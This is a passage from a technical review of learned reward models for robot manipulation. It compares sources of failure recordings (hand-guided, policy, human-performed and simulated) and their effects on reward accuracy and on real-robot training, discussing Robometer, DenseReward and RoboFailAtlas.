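- For policy failures, the robot attempted the task under an existing policy, and the researchers recorded whatever happened.
- For human failures, a person did the task by hand in the same scene and failed on purpose.
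- For simulated failures, the researchers rebuilt the scene in a simulator, replayed one successful attempt and disturbed it, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or shifting the place where it should go.

A person gave each real recording a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In the simulator, a program added 0.2 each time the robot reached the next of five ordered milestones, such as a firm grasp.

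The researchers then adapted a separate copy of Robometer to each source and tested the copies on 250 attempts by two other policies. Neither policy had supplied any of the failures, so a copy could not do well by recognising the behaviour of the policy it learned from. The table compares the sources by cost and by their effect on how well Robometer ranked the attempts.

| Source of failures | Recordings per task | Cost of one more recording | Effect on ranking |
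|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided | 5 | Highest, since the operator and robot go through it twice | Largest gain from five recordings |
| Policy | 20 | About half the collection time, still on the robot | Ten did as well as five hand-guided ones; twenty did harm |
| Human | 20 | Low, with no robot involved | Second-largest gain from five; little change with more |
| Simulated | 30 | Almost nothing once the scene exists, and no labelling | Gain up to ten; harm at 25 to 30 |

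### Robots trained with the adapted rewards

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then trained a real robot on three of the tasks. The robot used π0, a general-purpose policy that turns random noise into movements, and training changed only the noise. The researchers did one training run per task with each version of the reward, then tested each result in 20 attempts.

With the original Robometer, 24 of 60 attempts (40%) succeeded across the three tasks. With the four adapted versions, between 36 and 44 of 60 (60% to 73.3%) succeeded, and the version using hand-guided failures did best. The difference between the best and worst adapted versions is small enough that it could be due to chance. It is less likely that all four beat the original by chance, though a second training run could have given different results.

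Cup stacking accounts for much of the original reward's low average. The untrained policy stacked the cups in 45% of attempts, and practice with the original reward cut this to 5%. Some of the cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything, so it was rewarding how the table looked. This resembles the shortcut that *Video-Language Critic* warned about, in which a model responds to the right objects being present. The original reward did far better on the other two tasks, with 80% success at removing the lid and 35% at pouring.

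One pouring attempt is more like the fallen cup example. The robot moved the cup as if to pour but only partly completed the task, and a person scored the attempt 0.4. The original Robometer's score rose to 0.77 because the cup moved. After training on hand-guided failures, its final score was close to the person's. The version trained on simulated failures made nearly the same mistake as the original, yet the robot that practised with it poured successfully in 60% of attempts, so one badly scored video is evidently a poor guide to how well a reward will train a robot.

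During the robot's practice, a person told the training program whether each attempt had succeeded, and the program combined that verdict with Robometer's progress scores. As with ReWiND, the experiment therefore shows that the reward helped to guide the robot, but not that it could reject a near-miss unaided. It also shows that bad progress scores can make a robot worse at a task even when a person judges every attempt, as happened with stacking cups.

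The comparison also lacks a version of Robometer adapted on the successful demonstrations alone. Every adapted version was trained on data showing the robot, the objects and the table, unlike the original, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the scene. Training on how the scene looks at the start of successful attempts might have been enough to remove the cup-stacking error, without any failures. Even the original Robometer had been trained on thousands of failures. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which failures to collect than about what happens when there are none.

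### People failing on purpose

The human videos are the most relevant part of this study for Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. A person performed each task without a robot, once correctly and 19 times with a deliberate mistake. With five recordings per task from each source, these videos improved Robometer's ranking of robot attempts more than the robot's own recorded attempts did. The adapted reward also worked when it guided a real robot.

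So a reward model can learn something about robot failures by watching a person fail. This weakens one possible explanation for the poor results of rewards like LIV, which is that a human hand looks too different from a gripper for human video to teach a model to tell success from failure. The hand looked just as different here, though this model had also learned from a great deal of robot video. The result suggests that the lack of failures in the large human video collections matters, and that people could add them with little effort. For the cup example, someone without a robot could spend an afternoon filming themselves putting a cup on a shelf a few times and knocking it over a few more.

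The person in these videos worked at the robot's table with the same objects the robot used, which removed most of the visual difference between training and use. Keeping the objects the same also avoided a weakness of the staged falls in Something-Something, where a network can learn which objects are unable to stand. It is unclear whether failures filmed in strangers' kitchens would help as much. Deliberate mistakes may also differ from accidents. Someone knocking a cup over on purpose is unlikely to catch its base on the edge of the shelf exactly as a gripper does.

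### When more failures did harm

For two of the cheaper sources of failures, adding more recordings made the reward worse. With 20 policy recordings per task, Robometer ranked attempts less well than it had without adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to 10 per task, but at 25 to 30 the model performed worse than it had without adaptation.

Longer training may be to blame rather than the extra data. The program took three training steps for every recording, so a model with four times as much data also trained for about four times as long. A large model that trains for too long on a few scenes can lose some of what it learned earlier. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. They chose the amount of data for the robot experiments based on what worked best on the 250 test attempts, so the scores on those attempts are slightly too high.

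Visual realism began to matter as the amount of simulated data grew. With five recordings per task, images without surface textures worked as well as realistic ones. With ten, realistic images improved the model further, while untextured ones made it perform worse than it had at the start. The two sets came from different simulators, so visual realism may not be the only cause of the difference.

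GVL relies on prompting, and adding five failures from any of the sources to its prompt barely changed its scores. Tian and colleagues had better results with GVL, but they used GPT-5, while the later study by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used the older GPT-4o. The most successful prompts from Tian and colleagues also included a reward for every moment of a failed attempt. The prompts in the later study gave one score for the whole attempt, which indicates that something went wrong but not when.

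Thiruvenkadam and colleagues checked whether a team could use their test scores to choose among such rewards without training a robot on each. Across 15 combinations of a reward and a task, the correlation with the robot's eventual success was 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting successes. With so few combinations, correlations at least this strong would occur about 14% and 39% of the time, respectively, if there were no connection. The test scores did reflect the original Robometer's trouble with cup stacking, where it was the only reward to score poorly on both measures. Among the rest, a better score did not reliably mean a better-trained robot. This is a reason for caution about every offline figure in this literature, including those that favour adding failures.

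### Failures produced in bulk

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, generate failures in a simulator by interfering with a robot that would otherwise succeed. They shift the gripper's aim to make it miss, switch off collision avoidance to cause a collision, and twist the gripper while it carries an object to make the robot drop it. The target score rises until the mishap and then declines. If the robot recovers from a collision and finishes the job, the score drops and then climbs again. Together with recordings from other sources, the simulated attempts form a dataset of 26,579 attempts with a target score for every frame.

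A model trained on all of this data predicted the target score with an average error of 0.0809 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1312 when the failures were left out of training. But the test contained the same kinds of failure as the training set, with targets set by the same rules, and the model trained without failures had no examples of how quickly the score should fall after a collision. Failures also make up more than half of the collection, so removing them left much less training data. On real robot recordings, the full model's error was 0.259, three to six times as large as on each of the simulated sources.

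Fang and colleagues also used their reward to train a real robot. Adding it to an existing training method raised success at stacking cups from six attempts in ten to eight, and at putting a ball in a basket from four to seven. Because the comparison was with the same method without any progress reward, the results support using progress rewards but do not show whether a reward model trained without failures would have done as well.

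*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of robot failures among the five projects, with 85,969 failures in 124,354 attempts at 85 simulated tasks. The failures arose naturally as an existing policy, π0.5, tried the tasks, and the data include second tries and recoveries. Annotations for 29,500 attempts give the type of failure from a list of 36, the requirement it left unmet, and whether the robot recovered.

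Reward models trained on this collection separated successes from failures in its test set with a balanced accuracy of about 98%. They had trained on the same tasks, simulator and policy as the test, so this figure is weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere. On the same test, Robometer scored 71%, DenseReward 62% and the larger RoboReward model 51%, where guessing would score 50%. All three had trained on failures of some kind, including thousands of simulated collisions and drops for DenseReward. Their results are more informative because they show how poorly what a model learns from failures can carry over to a new setting.

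Judging success accurately did little to improve policies either. Zhao and colleagues trained policies for five simulated tasks, starting from an average success rate of 38.0%. Practice with the simulator's own success signal raised the rate to 40.8%. A learned reward for progress and success, with a balanced accuracy of almost 98%, raised it to 40.0%. When the reward also subtracted points for particular types of failure, the rate rose to 50.6%. Information about what had gone wrong apparently helped the policies more than an accurate judgment of success. Both learned rewards were trained on failures, and the study includes no version trained without them.

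### Coverage and label quality

A large set of failures can still omit the one that matters. DenseReward's simulated data includes objects that fall while the robot is carrying them, but no failure type covers an object that reaches its destination and then tips over. A model could learn every type and still score a cup tipped over on the shelf as a success. Researchers can control what goes wrong by disturbing the movement at a chosen moment, but they can only create failures they have thought of. Recording a policy captures failures that a robot really produces, but a different policy may fail in other ways.

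Zhao and colleagues measured the trade-off in spreading a fixed number of recordings over more tasks. With 4,739 recordings from ten tasks, their model's average error in judging progress was 0.176 over all 50 tasks and 0.120 on those ten. When the same number of recordings covered all 50 tasks, the overall error fell to 0.126 but the error on the original ten rose to 0.139, and only a larger collection reduced both.

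The labels can also be wrong. Some of Robometer's failures came from a project in which a robot generated its own tasks and a vision-language model judged the results. Some of the tasks were impossible, and others were already complete in the first frame. The researchers checked the labels with another model and discarded 45% of the recordings. In RoboFailAtlas, the simulator determines whether an attempt succeeded, so those labels are consistent. A Gemini model wrote the first drafts of the descriptions of what went wrong. It agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

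Simulated failures need checking too, because a disturbed robot sometimes succeeds anyway. A gripper aimed slightly off target may still catch the object, and the recording would then enter the collection mislabeled as a failure. Fang and colleagues discard such cases automatically by checking where the object ended up.

### Where the added recordings end

Adding failures to a training set also changes how its clips end. A recording of a cup lying motionless on the shelf with no hand in view supplies the missing failure, but it also breaks the link between an absent hand and success. If the model then stops rewarding fallen cups, either change could explain the improvement.

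The recordings can also introduce new cues. A successful attempt often stops soon after the task is done, while a failed one may run until time is up. Robometer uses eight frames from each of the two videos, whatever their lengths, so that it cannot judge an attempt by how long it took. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues kept a simulated failure only if everything had come to rest by the end, so a model cannot learn the shortcut of treating any scene still in motion as a failure. Both precautions are sensible, but neither study tested how much difference they made.

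Robometer deals with clip boundaries more directly than the other work in this group. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used EPIC-KITCHENS only for comparisons between videos because they considered its end times too unreliable for progress targets. For each of the other sources, they watched ten recordings and marked when the task was complete. Operators often kept recording while the robot returned to a resting position, so the team set a cutoff for each source, between 70% and 100% of the way through the recording, and treated every later frame as finished. This took about two minutes per source.

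In the cup example, a cutoff at 95% of a 60-frame clip falls at frame 57. If the cup has been standing since frame 50, the progress target is still below 1 during those seven frames, so some reward for withdrawing the hand remains. The yes-or-no part of the training leaves out frames in which the task is nearly complete, which should make the model less likely to treat a standing cup with a hand around it as a failure. The researchers base both measures on their view, from experience with the data, that late endings make a reward less accurate. They did not train a version without the cutoffs to measure the effect.

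None of the five projects trained two models on the same recordings cut at different moments. That comparison would be easiest with simulated recordings, since the simulator tracks exactly when the cup stops moving and when the gripper lets go.
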